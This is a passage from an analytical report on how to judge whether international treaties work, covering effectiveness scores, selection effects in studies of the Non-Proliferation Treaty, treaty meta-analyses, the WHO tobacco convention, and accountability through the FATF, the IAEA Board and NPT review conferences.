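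The collective optimum is also open to dispute, because people disagree about what would be best. An economist might cut pollution until cutting another tonne would cost more than it is worth, while an ecologist might insist on keeping it below the level that harms ecosystems. Hovi and colleagues acknowledge this disagreement but answer that every evaluation needs some standard and that the formula works with any of them. They advise against using a treaty's own target, which may be too easy. They also propose estimating the same optimum by several methods to see whether the results agree. The acid rain study gives reason to doubt that they will, since changing one assumption about damage moved the optimal cut in nitrogen from 21 percent to 45 percent.

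The score leaves out some of a regime's effects. A treaty might cut emissions efficiently while putting most of the cost on poor countries, or cause some new harm elsewhere. It could score well and still do more harm than good, a prospect Young called "disturbing". Hovi and colleagues defend the narrow score for its simplicity. A broader score would need either an optimum for every kind of effect or weights for adding the effects together, and people could dispute each of these. They would like to include more effects once the tools improve. Until then, anyone who uses a score to decide whether to keep a regime should look at its side effects separately.

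A regime can also teach governments about a problem before their behaviour changes. Hovi and colleagues note that the score misses this learning only if the learning never affects the behaviour that researchers measure. But that effect may come after the measurement ends. Thomas Gehring, whose work Helm and Sprinz discuss, thought that the acid rain regime's main effects included drawing Eastern European countries into common rules during the Cold War and stirring up domestic politics in countries that had refused to sign. These effects may not have changed emissions much by 1993.

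In *Determining Regime Effectiveness*, Young (2003) found much to recommend in the concept behind the Oslo-Potsdam solution but thought the problems with both the counterfactual and the optimum remained unsolved. He was not persuaded that a faulty measure is better than none. Hovi, Sprinz and Underdal (2003) replied in *Regime Effectiveness and the Oslo-Potsdam Solution* that the method was imperfect but not fundamentally flawed. They pointed out that most alternatives estimate only what difference a regime made, not whether it solved the problem.

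Young makes the stronger argument about single numbers, because a score of 0.31 that could easily be 0.11 is misleading on its own. But anyone who calls a regime a success or a failure is assuming something about what would have happened without it and what was possible. People who use the formula at least have to write those assumptions down, so others can challenge them.

### Effects over time

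The formula compares the three terms at one moment. *Dealing with the temporal domain of regime effectiveness* (Grundig, 2012) proposes measuring over the whole period a regime operates. Suppose two treaties each cut emissions from 100 to 70 units a year, one in its second year and the other in its ninth, and the optimum is 40 throughout. In the tenth year both score 0.5. Over the ten years, perfect cooperation would have avoided 600 units of pollution. The faster treaty avoided 270 and scores 0.45, while the slower one avoided 60 and scores 0.1.

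Grundig would also count the delay before a treaty takes effect. If governments spent five years negotiating the faster treaty when they could already have been cutting emissions, perfect cooperation would have avoided 900 units, and the treaty's score drops to 0.3. The fault may then lie with the governments that stalled, not with the officials who later ran the regime.

His last amendment concerns the harm or benefit that a regime's policies pass on to later periods. Greenhouse gases emitted this year will still cause damage long afterwards, so a score that covers only effects up to the present is incomplete. Including later effects requires deciding how much weight to give to people in the future, which economists disagree about.

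### When the harm is a rare catastrophe

In the acid rain study, researchers could at least measure actual performance. If a regime exists to prevent a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic, all three terms are probabilities that nobody observes. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 1 percent a year without the regime, 0.7 percent with it and 0.4 percent under the best possible regime. The score is 0.5, as in the first example. But thirty years would most likely pass without a catastrophe either way. The probability is 74 percent without the regime and 81 percent with it.

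The gap between no regime and the optimum is now 0.6 percentage points, so an error of 0.1 percentage points in the estimate of the actual risk would move the score by 0.17. Nobody can estimate the yearly chance of nuclear war that precisely.

The optimum is unlikely to be zero risk either. Helm and Sprinz give the example of a worldwide defence against asteroids, which most people would welcome in principle but which seems prohibitively expensive. So someone has to decide how much further risk reduction is worth.

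A researcher could instead score something countable, such as the number of nuclear-armed states. The non-proliferation regime scores 0.8 if the counterfactual is Kennedy's 25, the actual number is today's nine and the optimum is the treaty's five recognised nuclear-weapon states. It scores 0.64 if the optimum is full nuclear disarmament. Neither score reflects the size of the arsenals or the chance that somebody uses them. Emissions are a reasonable stand-in for acid damage because scientists understand fairly well how they cause it, but nobody has a comparable account of how the number of nuclear-armed states affects the chance of nuclear war.

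## Estimating what a treaty changed when states choose whether to join

One way to estimate what the NPT changed is to compare the states that joined with those that never did. Three of the four states that never joined (75 percent) have nuclear weapons. Of the about 186 states that joined and promised not to acquire any, only one (about half a percent) has them today. That state, North Korea, withdrew from the treaty before its first test.

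The comparison probably overstates the treaty's effect, because India, Israel and Pakistan had reasons to keep open the option of building a bomb, and joining would have meant giving it up. This is a *selection effect*, a misleading pattern that arises because the states that join a treaty already differ from those that stay out.

### Three kinds of member

CSIS describes three kinds of state that might join the NPT. The first never wanted nuclear weapons. It joins gladly, because it gives up nothing it wants, gains access to civilian nuclear technology and avoids the disapproval of other governments. The second is planning a weapons programme but joins reluctantly, under pressure from allies and for fear of becoming a pariah. Once it is a member, inspectors may notice a secret programme and other states may respond with sanctions or force, so it gives up the plan. In the third, one government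 ratifies the treaty willingly and a later one regrets it. The new leaders could withdraw, but expelling the inspectors would reveal what they intend to do.

The treaty has no effect on the uninterested state and may have a large effect on the other two. Its total effect therefore depends on how many members of each kind there are, which a dataset can't show if it records all three as members without weapons. Asking governments would not help, because those that secretly want the bomb have every reason to deny it, and some that never wanted it come under suspicion anyway.

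States' reasons for joining a nuclear treaty overlap with their reasons for not wanting nuclear weapons. *Why States Join Multilateral Nuclear Arms Control, Nonproliferation, and Disarmament Treaties* sorts scholars' explanations for joining into national security, international pressure, global norms, benefits that come with the treaty, and domestic politics. For instance, an ally under American nuclear protection has less need for its own nuclear weapons and faces pressure from Washington to join. A researcher who looked only at membership would credit the treaty with restraint that the alliance produced.

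An invented example shows how large a selection effect can be. Suppose there are 100 states and a treaty that changes nothing:

| | States with no interest in weapons | States that might want them |
|---|---|---|
| Members | 76 | 4 |
| Non-members | 4 | 16 |
| Yearly chance of pursuing weapons, inside or outside the treaty | 1% | 10% |

The average yearly chance is 1.45 percent among members and 8.2 percent among non-members. The non-members' figure is almost six times as high, which makes the treaty look effective even though it has not restrained any state.

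If a lottery had decided which states joined, members and non-members would have been alike on average, and the difference in their outcomes would have measured the treaty's effect. Because governments decide for themselves, researchers use the next best method and compare members with similar non-members. In the example, comparing only interested states gives 10 percent for both members and non-members, so the false effect disappears.

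### Fuhrmann and Lupu's matched countries

Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu took this approach in *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* (2016). They first tallied 13 earlier quantitative studies of the NPT. Six found less proliferation among members, and the other seven found mixed results or no significant relationship. According to CSIS, the studies disagree partly because weapons programmes are secret, so researchers have to judge when each one began and ended, and partly because so few countries have built a bomb that reclassifying a handful of events can change a study's conclusion.

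Fuhrmann and Lupu's unit of analysis is the country-year, or one country in one year. Brazil in 1985, for example, counts as outside the treaty because Brazil joined only after the Cold War. For the years 1970 to 2000, they estimated how likely each country was to have ratified, based on its observable characteristics. These included a measure of its earlier preferences about treaties, which matters a great deal because no dataset records how much a government wants the bomb. They then matched country-years inside the treaty with very similar ones outside it and compared how often countries in each group pursued nuclear weapons.

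The estimated chance of pursuing weapons in a given year was 6.65 percent outside the treaty and 1.14 percent inside it. Over ten years, the chance of pursuing them at least once would be:

outside: 1 − (1 − 0.0665)¹⁰ ≈ 50 percent

inside: 1 − (1 − 0.0114)¹⁰ ≈ 11 percent

This conversion assumes that a country's chance of pursuing weapons is the same every year and independent of what happened in earlier years. Neither is likely to be true, because governments that want weapons tend to go on wanting them. If the 6.65 percent is an average of two equal groups, one with a yearly chance of zero and one with a yearly chance of 13.3 percent, then about 38 percent of the countries would pursue weapons within ten years, rather than 50 percent. The conversion also treats the yearly figure as the chance of starting a programme. If it partly reflects programmes already running, one long programme is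 counted many times and the ten-year figures are too high.

The 6.65 percent estimate is more plausible for countries like those in the matched sample, which had comparable counterparts outside the treaty, and should not be applied to every member. Across all 186 non-nuclear members, it would mean about 12 countries turning to nuclear weapons in the first year without the treaty, while CSIS estimates that some dozens of countries have the money and skill to build a bomb.

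### Whether the data can answer the question

Matching does not explain why only one of two similar countries joined a treaty. The reason may be harmless, such as a slow legislature. But one government may have secretly wanted a bomb, in which case matching has not removed the selection effect.

In the example of the 100 states, suppose a quarter of the states that might want weapons hide their interest so well that a researcher classes them as uninterested. Among all the states classed as uninterested, members then have a 1.1 percent chance of pursuing weapons each year, and non-members have a 5.5 percent chance. This gap is close to the one Fuhrmann and Lupu found, even though the treaty in the example has no effect.

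The example assumes very strong sorting, with 80 percent of the states that might want weapons staying out of the treaty, compared with 5 percent of the others. Fuhrmann and Lupu ran sensitivity tests, which calculate how strong an unmeasured factor would have to be to overturn a result, and found that it would take a quite strong one to reverse the direction of theirs. That is less reassuring here than it would be for many subjects, because the most likely hidden factor is the wish for nuclear weapons, which could easily have a strong influence on both whether a state joins a treaty against them and whether it tries to build them. A weaker hidden factor could also shrink the estimated effect considerably without reversing it.

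CSIS therefore suspects that the NPT's effect is what the econometricians Joshua Angrist and Jörn-Steffen Pischke call a fundamentally unidentified question, one where the available data cannot separate the cause from other influences. More years of the same data would make the estimate more precise without removing the bias. One possible solution is an instrumental variable, something that pushed certain states into the treaty but did not otherwise affect their nuclear plans. It would partly substitute for assigning membership by lottery, but it is hard to think of a pressure to join the NPT that had nothing to do with nuclear weapons.

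CSIS still considers Fuhrmann and Lupu's estimate the most credible statistical answer, which seems fair. The estimate is reasonable evidence that the treaty restrained some states, but much weaker evidence that it cut the chance by a factor of six.

The estimate may also be out of date. *The Changing Face of Nuclear Proliferation* (Jeff Kaplow, 2024) examines how the causes of proliferation and the routes to a weapon have changed over time. If they have changed, an estimate based on 1970 to 2000 could be a poor guide to what would happen if members left the treaty now.

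### What case histories add

Historians can sometimes find out what a government wanted, which the statistics don't show. Etel Solingen, for example, found that Japan decided against the bomb before it decided to ratify the treaty. To show that the treaty restrained a government, a historian would need evidence that its leaders wanted a weapon and dropped the idea because of the inspectors or the consequences of leaving the treaty.

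Case histories rule out the strictest version of the pessimists' argument, which is that the NPT did nothing but sort states by their intentions. If that were true, no member would have had a secret weapons programme, yet CSIS lists Libya, Iran, Syria, North Korea and Iraq as members that tried to cheat. The treaty did not deter these five from trying, but their cases show that it had members who were interested in weapons and whom it could have constrained.

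The treaty may have constrained its members later on. No country has built a nuclear weapon while under the treaty and its safeguards, and North Korea left three years before its first test in 2006. Inspections helped to uncover the North Korean and Iranian programmes, which allowed other governments to respond with sanctions. CSIS also counts Israel's air strikes on Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007 as enforcement that the treaty assisted. The Syrian strike is a doubtful example because the IAEA had largely missed the site, so Israel must have learned about it some other way. The IAEA also missed Iraq's secret programme before 1991.

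A case history also has to address rival explanations. Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, whose formal model CSIS discusses, argue that the United States and the Soviet Union colluded to keep the bomb from spreading and held back their own allies. If so, the treaty might largely be a written version of a bargain the superpowers would have enforced anyway. This explanation fits the Cold War better than the years since. China, France, Argentina and Brazil all joined after the Cold War ended, and the members extended the treaty indefinitely in 1995, when the Soviet Union no longer existed.

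Case studies share some of the weaknesses of the statistics. The starting dates of secret programmes are uncertain, and historians can find little evidence of ambitions that governments never wrote down. The best-documented countries may also be unusual. A few good cases can show that the treaty restrained at least one country, but not how many of its 186 non-nuclear members it restrained.

### What thirty quiet years can prove

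The treaty's ultimate purpose, preventing nuclear war, poses a different statistical problem, because there are no events to compare. Suppose a catastrophe has not happened in 30 years. The highest yearly risk that is reasonably consistent with this record is the one that would produce 30 quiet years only 5 percent of the time:

(1 − p)³⁰ = 0.05, so p ≈ 0.095

Statisticians use the rule of three to estimate risk when an event has not yet happened. After *n* years without one, the 95 percent upper limit on the yearly risk is about 3 ÷ *n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. After 30 years the limit is 10 percent, or about one catastrophe a decade on average. An institution could therefore see no catastrophes for 30 years even if the danger it exists to prevent was very high.

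No state has used a nuclear weapon in war since August 1945. The NPT came into force about 24 years later, in 1970, and about 56 years have passed since. By the rule of three, the yearly risk could have been up to 12.5 percent before the treaty and up to 5.4 percent after it. The second limit is lower only because the second period is longer, so it is not evidence that the treaty reduced the risk. Both records also fit a risk that was close to zero throughout, or one that rose after 1970. Showing that the risk is below 1 percent a year would take about 300 years without nuclear use, assuming the risk stays constant.

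Counting countries separately doesn't solve the problem. Suppose 180 members go 30 years without any of them building a weapon under safeguards. That is 5,400 country-years without an event, so the upper limit on each country's yearly chance of building one is 3 ÷ 5,400, or about 0.06 percent. But with 180 countries, the chance that at least one does so in a given year can be about 10 percent, as before.

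Researchers can learn more from events that happen more often, which is one reason to study attempts to get nuclear weapons instead of studying nuclear wars.

### Pooling studies of many treaties

When one treaty offers too little evidence, researchers can combine studies of many. In 2022 a team led by Steven Hoffman, a scholar of global health law at York University in Canada, published the first such analysis to cover treaties in general. As Hoffman explained on Democracy Without Borders, the team searched 11 databases, went through 24,096 records and found 224 quantitative studies of what treaties had changed. It pooled the results of the 82 better ones.

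*Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, a summary for policymakers by Poirier and Hoffman, reports that only trade and finance treaties had measurable intended effects. Treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime issues and security did not. Surprisingly, studies linked the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade to less child labour and easier migration. The worst results were for the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child, which studies linked to more child labour and worse human rights practices.

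The team also tested four features of treaty design outside trade and finance. Procedures for complaints, oversight and transparency made no measurable difference. Enforcement, such as financial penalties or expulsion, was the only one of the four associated with better results. This seems to support the enforcement school, but the number of treaties behind it is very small. Yun, in *Most international treaties are ineffective, Canadian study finds*, gives the counts:

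| Policy area | Treaties examined | Treaties with enforcement mechanisms | Measurable intended effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trade and finance | 20 | 9 | Yes |
| Environment | 5 | 2 | No |
| Human rights, humanitarian, maritime and security | 28 | 0 | No |

By these counts, the enforcement finding outside trade rests on two environmental treaties, so anything else those two had in common could explain the result. None of the security treaties had an enforcement mechanism, so the analysis has no direct evidence of how one would affect arms control. Poirier and Hoffman nonetheless advise that future treaties outside trade and finance are unlikely to be worth the effort without enforcement.

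The definition of enforcement also matters when there are so few cases. The plan for the project, *International law’s effects on health and its social determinants*, gave "naming and shaming", fines and legal penalties as examples of enforcement. Naming and shaming depends on publicity, but the final analysis tested transparency separately and found no benefit. Publishing a plan in advance still makes it harder for researchers to choose their comparisons after seeing the results.

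Pooling studies does not remove a selection effect that they share. Repressive governments may sign human rights treaties for the diplomatic rewards, as Poirier and Hoffman suggest, which would make the treaties look harmful. Governments may sign trade agreements with countries they expect to trade with more anyway, which would make those agreements look useful. Long-term trends can also distort the results. Some newer studies found that human rights improved after ratification, but Chilton and Posner (2018) argued in *Treaties and Human Rights* that the improvement may come from long-term trends that the studies had not taken into account.

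Effects on tariffs and effects on torture are also hard to compare. To put such different results on one scale, the team converted them to Z-statistics, which divide an estimated effect by its standard error, a measure of the estimate's uncertainty. Suppose one treaty raises trade by 2 percent with a standard error of half a point, and another cuts deaths by 20 percent with a standard error of 10 points. The first has a Z-statistic of 4 and the second has 2, even though the second treaty may have done far more good. Trade treaties have an advantage on this scale because governments keep detailed trade statistics but hide their weapons programmes.

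The team also found larger effects when studies measured from a treaty's signing than from its ratification or entry into force. Poirier and Hoffman take this as a sign that negotiating and signing may influence governments more than the legal obligation does. It could also mean that governments sign when they are already changing their behavior.

For security treaties, the evidence supports a weaker claim than "Not really," Poirier's answer to the title question of Nautilus' *Do International Treaties Work?* Poirier and Hoffman themselves write that many treaties outside trade either have not worked or have not been studied rigorously enough. An average that does not separate these two cases is compatible with a large effect from one treaty, such as the NPT.

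*Conventional Arms Control Agreements in Europe* (Lippert 2024) compares 22 agreements since the First World War to find what separates those that work from those that don't. It uses qualitative comparative analysis, which looks for combinations of conditions that recur among successes or failures. The four conditions are rivalry between great powers, limits on national forces, demilitarised areas, and delegation of tasks to a separate body. If each is either present or absent, there are 16 possible combinations for 22 cases, so most combinations can have no more than two examples. The method can suggest which designs tend to succeed, but it does not estimate what would have happened without an agreement.

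*Network Context and the Effectiveness of International Agreements* examines bilateral defence agreements, which cover activities such as joint exercises and sharing secrets. These agreements lead to more cooperation when the two countries have many partners in common. The study attributes this to policies growing more alike, but countries with many shared partners might also have cooperated more without an agreement. Either way, an effect measured among close partners may not carry over to rivals.

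### A treaty that nearly every state joined

When almost every state has joined a treaty, few non-members remain to compare with members. The World Health Organization's Framework Convention on Tobacco Control, adopted in 2003, had 181 parties by 2019. The treaty could also affect countries that stayed out, for instance by changing attitudes to smoking or leading tobacco companies to move their marketing. *Impact of the WHO Framework Convention on Tobacco Control* (Hoffman, Poirier and colleagues, 2019) therefore compared the world before and after the treaty.

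They used data on cigarette consumption in 71 countries from 1970 to 2015, covering over 95 percent of the world's cigarettes. World consumption per adult had been falling since about 1985, so a further fall after 2003 would not by itself show that the treaty had an effect. To find out whether consumption fell faster after 2003, they used an *interrupted time series*, which takes the trend before an event as the counterfactual and tests whether the trend breaks when the event occurs. If consumption goes from 1,000 cigarettes per adult to 990 and then 978, the yearly changes are −10 and −12, and the researchers test for a jump or a bend in those changes.

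It found no significant break in 2003. If anything, the decline slowed, by about 24 cigarettes per adult a year, with a 95 percent confidence interval from about −1 to 49. This makes an immediate acceleration of the decline unlikely, though a gradual one is still possible. Moving the break to 1999, when negotiations began, or to the year the treaty became binding in each country gave much the same result.

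A second method used each country's economy, politics, tobacco industry and level of development to predict how much its people would have smoked after 2003. By 2008 the average adult was smoking 150 more cigarettes a year than predicted, but only a gap of more than 364, about one a day, would have fallen outside the model's 95 percent range. So this method could have missed a fairly large effect in either direction.

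The world average combined opposite results in richer and poorer countries. By 2013, adults in high-income countries were smoking over 1,000 fewer cigarettes a year than the model predicted, while those in low- and middle-income countries were smoking over 500 more. The treaty may not have caused either change, because the European Union required new members to adopt strict tobacco rules and rising incomes elsewhere made cigarettes more affordable. Hoffman and colleagues also suggest that companies facing tighter rules in rich countries may have shifted their attention to poorer ones. In that case, the treaty might have reduced smoking in some places and increased it in others.

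Both methods assume that the years before 2003 are a good guide to what would have happened afterwards without the treaty. Perhaps the decline would have levelled off without it, because the people most willing to quit had already done so. In that case, a steady decline would mean the treaty had worked, but the interrupted time series would show no effect. The null result also applies only to the treaty, not to the measures it recommends, such as higher taxes and advertising bans. Other studies have found that these measures work where governments fully carry them out.

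Some benefits would not show up in consumption figures. *The WHO FCTC's lessons for addressing the commercial determinants of health* describes how Uruguay relied on the convention to defend a tobacco measure in a legal dispute. The article also says that the convention's success has inspired calls for similar treaties on other health risks. Anyone who makes those calls because of the convention's effect on smoking should be read with caution, since nobody has detected an effect on world consumption.

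An interrupted time series would be far less informative about the NPT. Leaving aside South Africa, which built a few weapons and then dismantled them, four states acquired nuclear weapons in the 18 years to 1963 and five more in the 63 years since. The pace has slowed from about one every four or five years to one every 13. But a researcher has only nine dates to work with, and one of the later five is China's first test in 1964, before the treaty existed. According to CSIS, that test also prompted the United States and the Soviet Union to start working together against the spread of nuclear weapons, so even a clear break around 1970 could reflect their pressure on other states as much as the treaty.

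## How an evaluation leads to consequences for those responsible

Even a convincing estimate of a treaty's effects has no consequences unless someone must answer for the result to people who can act on it. Grant and Keohane (2005), in *Accountability and Abuses of Power in World Politics*, describe accountability as the right of some actors to hold others to a set of standards, judge whether they have met them, and impose sanctions if they have not. Bovens (2007), in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, describes a similar relation in public administration, in which an actor must explain its conduct to a *forum*, such as a parliament, a court or an audit office.

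Accountability therefore needs a standard, information, a forum that judges, and a consequence, and the process can stop at any of them.

The standard may be too vague. The NPT's promise of disarmament, for example, has no deadline and no target number of warheads, so when other members complain that the five nuclear-weapon states have done too little, the five can always point to some step they have taken.

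The actor being held to account usually has most of the information and can withhold it. Publishing the information isn't enough to ensure accountability. Bovens points out that transparency does not oblige any particular body to examine what an organisation releases, and Grant and Keohane argue that transparency achieves little without standards and sanctions.

People may also disagree about who is entitled to judge. Grant and Keohane find that some would give this right to those who entrusted the actor with its power, and others to those its actions affect. The World Bank answers mainly to the governments that fund it. Grant and Keohane cite Joseph Stiglitz, the bank's former chief economist, who had to leave after antagonising the US government. Poor people affected by the bank's loans have no comparable power over it.

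Finally, a forum may be unable to impose a consequence. Grant and Keohane list seven ways to impose one, from dismissing an official or cutting a budget to damaging a reputation, and most of them work best against the weak. A poor country that depends on aid has to listen to its lenders, while a great power mostly risks the disapproval of its peers. Grant and Keohane conclude that international organisations, which critics often call unaccountable, are in many respects more accountable than powerful states.

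### Dividing the responsibility

An evaluation can help establish who should answer for a bad result. Suppose a treaty caps emissions at 70 units, the best possible result is 40, and the members emit 80. The members answer for the 10 units above the cap, because they broke the rule. The governments that set the cap at 70 answer for the other 30, because that harm would have continued even if every member had complied. Someone who knew only that emissions were 40 units too high could not divide responsibility this way. *An Interactionist View of Accountability* quotes the political scientist Johan Olsen, who counts "assigning causality and responsibility" as part of accountability.

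Responsibility for a failure is sometimes shared between those who broke a rule and those who wrote it. Tanker captains before 1978 broke the limit on oil discharges, but governments had written a limit that almost nobody could check at sea. If a poor country cannot produce the reports a treaty requires, the richer members who wrote the requirement may be more responsible for the failure than it is.

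The same governments set the whaling quotas and had to follow them. They had little reason to hold themselves to account for setting the quotas too high, and they could all point to a good record of compliance.

By the time a rule has visibly failed, the people who wrote it have often moved on. Bovens calls this the problem of many hands, and describes the conduct of large organisations as an interplay of "fatherless traditions and orphaned decisions". A forum can blame the organisation as a whole, the person at the top, every member equally, or each person according to their contribution. Bovens finds the last option the most morally adequate. For a treaty, it would mean finding out which governments insisted on the weak clauses, which is hard if they negotiated in private. Cutting a secretariat's budget or replacing its head is much easier, even when the secretariat only carried out what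 governments had agreed.

### Who does the evaluating

The choice of evaluator affects both what it can find out and whether anyone hears about it.

| Evaluator | Access | Independence | Power to publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| The actor itself | Complete | Least | Chooses what to release |
| Peers, such as other member governments | Whatever members grant one another | Limited, because each will have its own turn | Usually needs the group's approval |
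| A treaty's secretariat | Whatever the treaty grants | Depends on members for money and appointments | Often reports to members, who control release |
| Independent auditors and researchers | Legal powers for some, public records for others | Greatest, though funders can matter | Usually free to publish |

Actors know the most about their own conduct but also have the strongest reasons to judge it favorably, and this applies to AI companies testing their own models. Independent evaluators can also be wrong. In 1995 Greenpeace claimed that the Brent Spar, an oil installation that Shell wanted to dispose of in the North Sea, contained 5,000 tons of oil. According to Grant and Keohane, Greenpeace later admitted that it had greatly overestimated the amount, and an independent marine certification body broadly confirmed Shell's much lower figure. Shell had an interest in reporting a low figure,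 but it also had access to the installation.

An evaluator does not need the power to punish. Bovens notes that national audit offices can usually expose waste and suggest improvements but not enforce them. They report to a parliament, which can put pressure on a minister. This works only if the parliament is willing to use its power.

### Rating laws and results separately

The Financial Action Task Force, which the G7 governments founded in 1989 to combat money laundering, evaluates a country by sending officials from other countries to visit for about two weeks. They grade the country's laws against 40 recommendations and separately grade how well the laws work on 11 outcomes, such as whether prosecutors convict money launderers and whether criminals lose their profits.

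In the round of evaluations that began in 2014, poor results alone could put a country under special review. This could happen, for example, if a country received one of the two lowest of four grades on at least nine of the 11 outcomes, including the lowest grade on at least two. Countries with serious weaknesses that agree to a plan for fixing them go on a public "grey list". In 2021 the economists Mizuho Kida and Simon Paetzold estimated that listing reduced a country's capital inflows by an average of 7.6 percent of GDP. The task force can therefore impose a substantial financial cost without a court or the Security Council.

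In 2022 the task force reported that 76 percent of countries had satisfactory laws, up from 36 percent in 2012, but results lagged far behind. About half of the countries, for example, had the laws needed to identify the real owners of companies, but only 9 percent performed well enough at keeping criminals from hiding behind companies and trusts. A rating based only on countries' laws would not have shown most of that problem.

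Critics doubt that the second set of grades measures results. The researcher Ronald Pol argues that many of the 11 "outcomes" are activities, such as supervising banks or sharing information, that may not reduce crime. The grades also don't account for how a country would have done without the task force. A country with honest police and capable courts could have scored well anyway, so a high grade is not evidence of effectiveness as defined in this report.

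The effect on crime may be small. The UN Office on Drugs and Crime estimated in 2011 that authorities seized or froze less than 1 percent of the criminal money passing through the financial system, probably around 0.2 percent. That figure is old and rough, and it leaves out any laundering that the rules deterred. But if it is still roughly right, the people who wrote the 40 recommendations need to explain why authorities seize so little even though countries have increasingly adopted them. The task force's grading system is meant to hold its members to account and doesn't cover the people who designed it.

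Another complaint is that grey-listing hurts the wrong people. Most grey-listed countries have been poor or middle-income, although Turkey and the United Arab Emirates have also spent time on the list. Banks sometimes drop whole groups of customers, including charities, to avoid paying to check them. Some governments also have little left to lose from being listed. In 2025 the task force's stricter blacklist consisted of North Korea, Iran and Myanmar. Twenty years earlier, Grant and Keohane gave North Korea and Myanmar as examples of autocracies that are very hard to hold accountable because they depend so little on the rest of the world.

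### From the inspectors to the Security Council

The IAEA's inspectors can report a breach of safeguards but can't punish it. The director general passes their findings to the 35-country Board of Governors, which votes on whether a state is in non-compliance and whether to report it to the UN Security Council. The Council can impose sanctions, unless one of its five permanent members vetoes them. *Controlling the Bomb* (1993), an American policy paper, described the agency as reluctant to accuse its members, because it tried to reach decisions by consensus and relied on their cooperation.

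The Board has nevertheless reported both North Korea and Iran more than once:

| State | Board's finding | Report to the Council | The Council's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| North Korea | April 1993 | April 1993 | Asked it to reconsider leaving the NPT, without sanctions |
| North Korea | February 2003 | February 2003 | No sanctions until after its first nuclear test, in October 2006 |
| Iran | September 2005 | February 2006 | Demands in July 2006, sanctions in December |
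| Iran | June 2025 | September 2026 | Heard the IAEA's chief in October; Russia and China can veto action |

In the first North Korean case, inspectors had good evidence. They had become more demanding after missing Iraq's secret programme, and in 1992 they took samples that did not match North Korea's account of how much plutonium it had produced. When they asked to see two more sites, North Korea refused, and in March 1993 it announced that it would leave the treaty. The Board reported the case within weeks, but China opposed sanctions, and North Korea traded so little that it was hard to threaten with them. In 1994 the United States negotiated a deal that froze North Korea's plutonium production for eight years. After the deal collapsed in 2002, North Korea expelled the inspectors and left the treaty. The Board reported it a second time, but no sanctions followed for more than three years.

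In 2006 Russia and China voted for Security Council sanctions on Iran. The Council suspended them under a 2015 agreement that limited Iran's nuclear programme. Iran's referral to the Council was only partly responsible for that agreement, because the United States and the European Union had imposed heavy sanctions of their own.

The latest case started with uranium traces at sites that Iran had not declared. The Jerusalem Post's *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UNSC* explains that the IAEA had investigated the traces for years before its Board found Iran in non-compliance on 12 June 2025. Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear facilities the next day, and the United States soon joined. Iran has kept inspectors out of the bombed sites ever since. The IAEA estimates that before the attacks Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to up to 60 percent, enough for ten weapons if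 enriched further. It believes that more than 200 kilograms remain at one site but cannot verify this.

In September 2026 the IAEA Board voted 23 to 3 to report Iran to the UN Security Council, with Russia, China and Niger opposed and eight members abstaining. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) describes Council action as unlikely. Russia and China said in a joint statement with Iran that the decision "lacks a legal basis". Sanctions had also returned in 2025, so even a united Council would have had fewer new penalties to threaten.

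Iran and Western governments disagree about why the information is missing. In November the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling", according to *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026). Iran's ambassador to the agency, Reza Najafi, had told the Board in September that the strikes had made safe access "materially impossible". *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026), from the Iranian state broadcaster Press TV, reports his argument that blaming Iran reverses cause and effect. Iran also told the agency that it could not discuss monitoring under threat of attack but would resume its safeguards obligations once conditions allowed, according to *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring can't proceed* (The New Indian Express, 2026).

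Grant and Keohane exclude unilateral force from their definition of accountability, because accountability requires people to recognise both the standard and the authority of whoever enforces it. Governments nevertheless often describe a military strike as holding a state accountable. The Iranian case also gives a practical reason to exclude force. After the strikes destroyed or badly damaged Iran's enrichment plants, the agency lost track of the uranium, and any later judgement depends on information about it.

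The Board sent the Council findings about the same country in both 2006 and 2026. The later referral came after a war, which complicates the comparison, but the main difference was the position of two permanent members. Grant and Keohane think accountability will remain hard to achieve unless forums can impose sanctions fairly consistently on all violators. Such consistency is unlikely when five states, each with its own allies, can veto sanctions.

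### When members judge one another by consensus

The 2026 NPT review conference ended without an agreed judgement, and its president, Do Hung Viet, never put the final draft to the delegates. "No one [state] blocked consensus because I realized there was not consensus," he said, according to the Arms Control Association. He wanted to stay neutral, but his choice meant that no government had to formally reject the text and defend its decision.

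Consensus is hard to reach in a large group even if most members are easy-going. Suppose each of 130 delegations had only a 1 percent chance of objecting to a draft, independently of the others. The chance that none would object is 0.99¹³⁰, or about 27 percent. The chance is lower for a text that criticises a state, because that state will almost certainly object. Agreed texts therefore tend to leave out the most serious failures, so a mild report is poor evidence that members behaved well.

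The Board of Governors avoids this problem by voting. Iran's mission complained that the Board had adopted the September resolution "nonconsensually", but if the Board had required consensus, there would have been no resolution. The review conferences' rules also allow a two-thirds vote on matters of substance once efforts at consensus have failed, but by custom members keep to consensus.

Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, attributes each of the last three failures to deadlock over a single regional issue, and argues that the conferences should not focus on such issues even if they cannot ignore them. That might produce more agreed documents. But Iran's safeguards and the safety of Ukraine's nuclear plants are among the most important issues for members to review, and a conference that reached agreement by avoiding them would be a weak forum.

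Removing one dispute may not be enough. Viet called the paragraph on Iran "a very important reason" for the impasse but also mentioned difficulties in other sections. Khotcholava (2026), in *The fault lines that persist six months on*, finds continuing divisions over disarmament, non-proliferation and peaceful uses of nuclear technology. The members also disagree on how much the failure matters. Viet called a third failure "disastrous", while Russia's foreign ministry did not consider it a tragedy, according to RIA Novosti's *МИД не считает трагедией отсутствие документа на конференции по ДНЯО* (2026).

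Consensus has an advantage, because a government finds it harder to disown a text it accepted. It can also produce major decisions, as in 1995, when members extended the NPT indefinitely without a vote. One compromise is to require agreement from every state except the one being judged. In 1992 the Conference on Security and Co-operation in Europe adopted this rule, called "consensus minus one", for gross violations of its commitments, and used it that year to suspend Yugoslavia. The rule would have helped less at the NPT conference, where a state under criticism can usually find at least one other state to object with it.

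### Objections to judging by results

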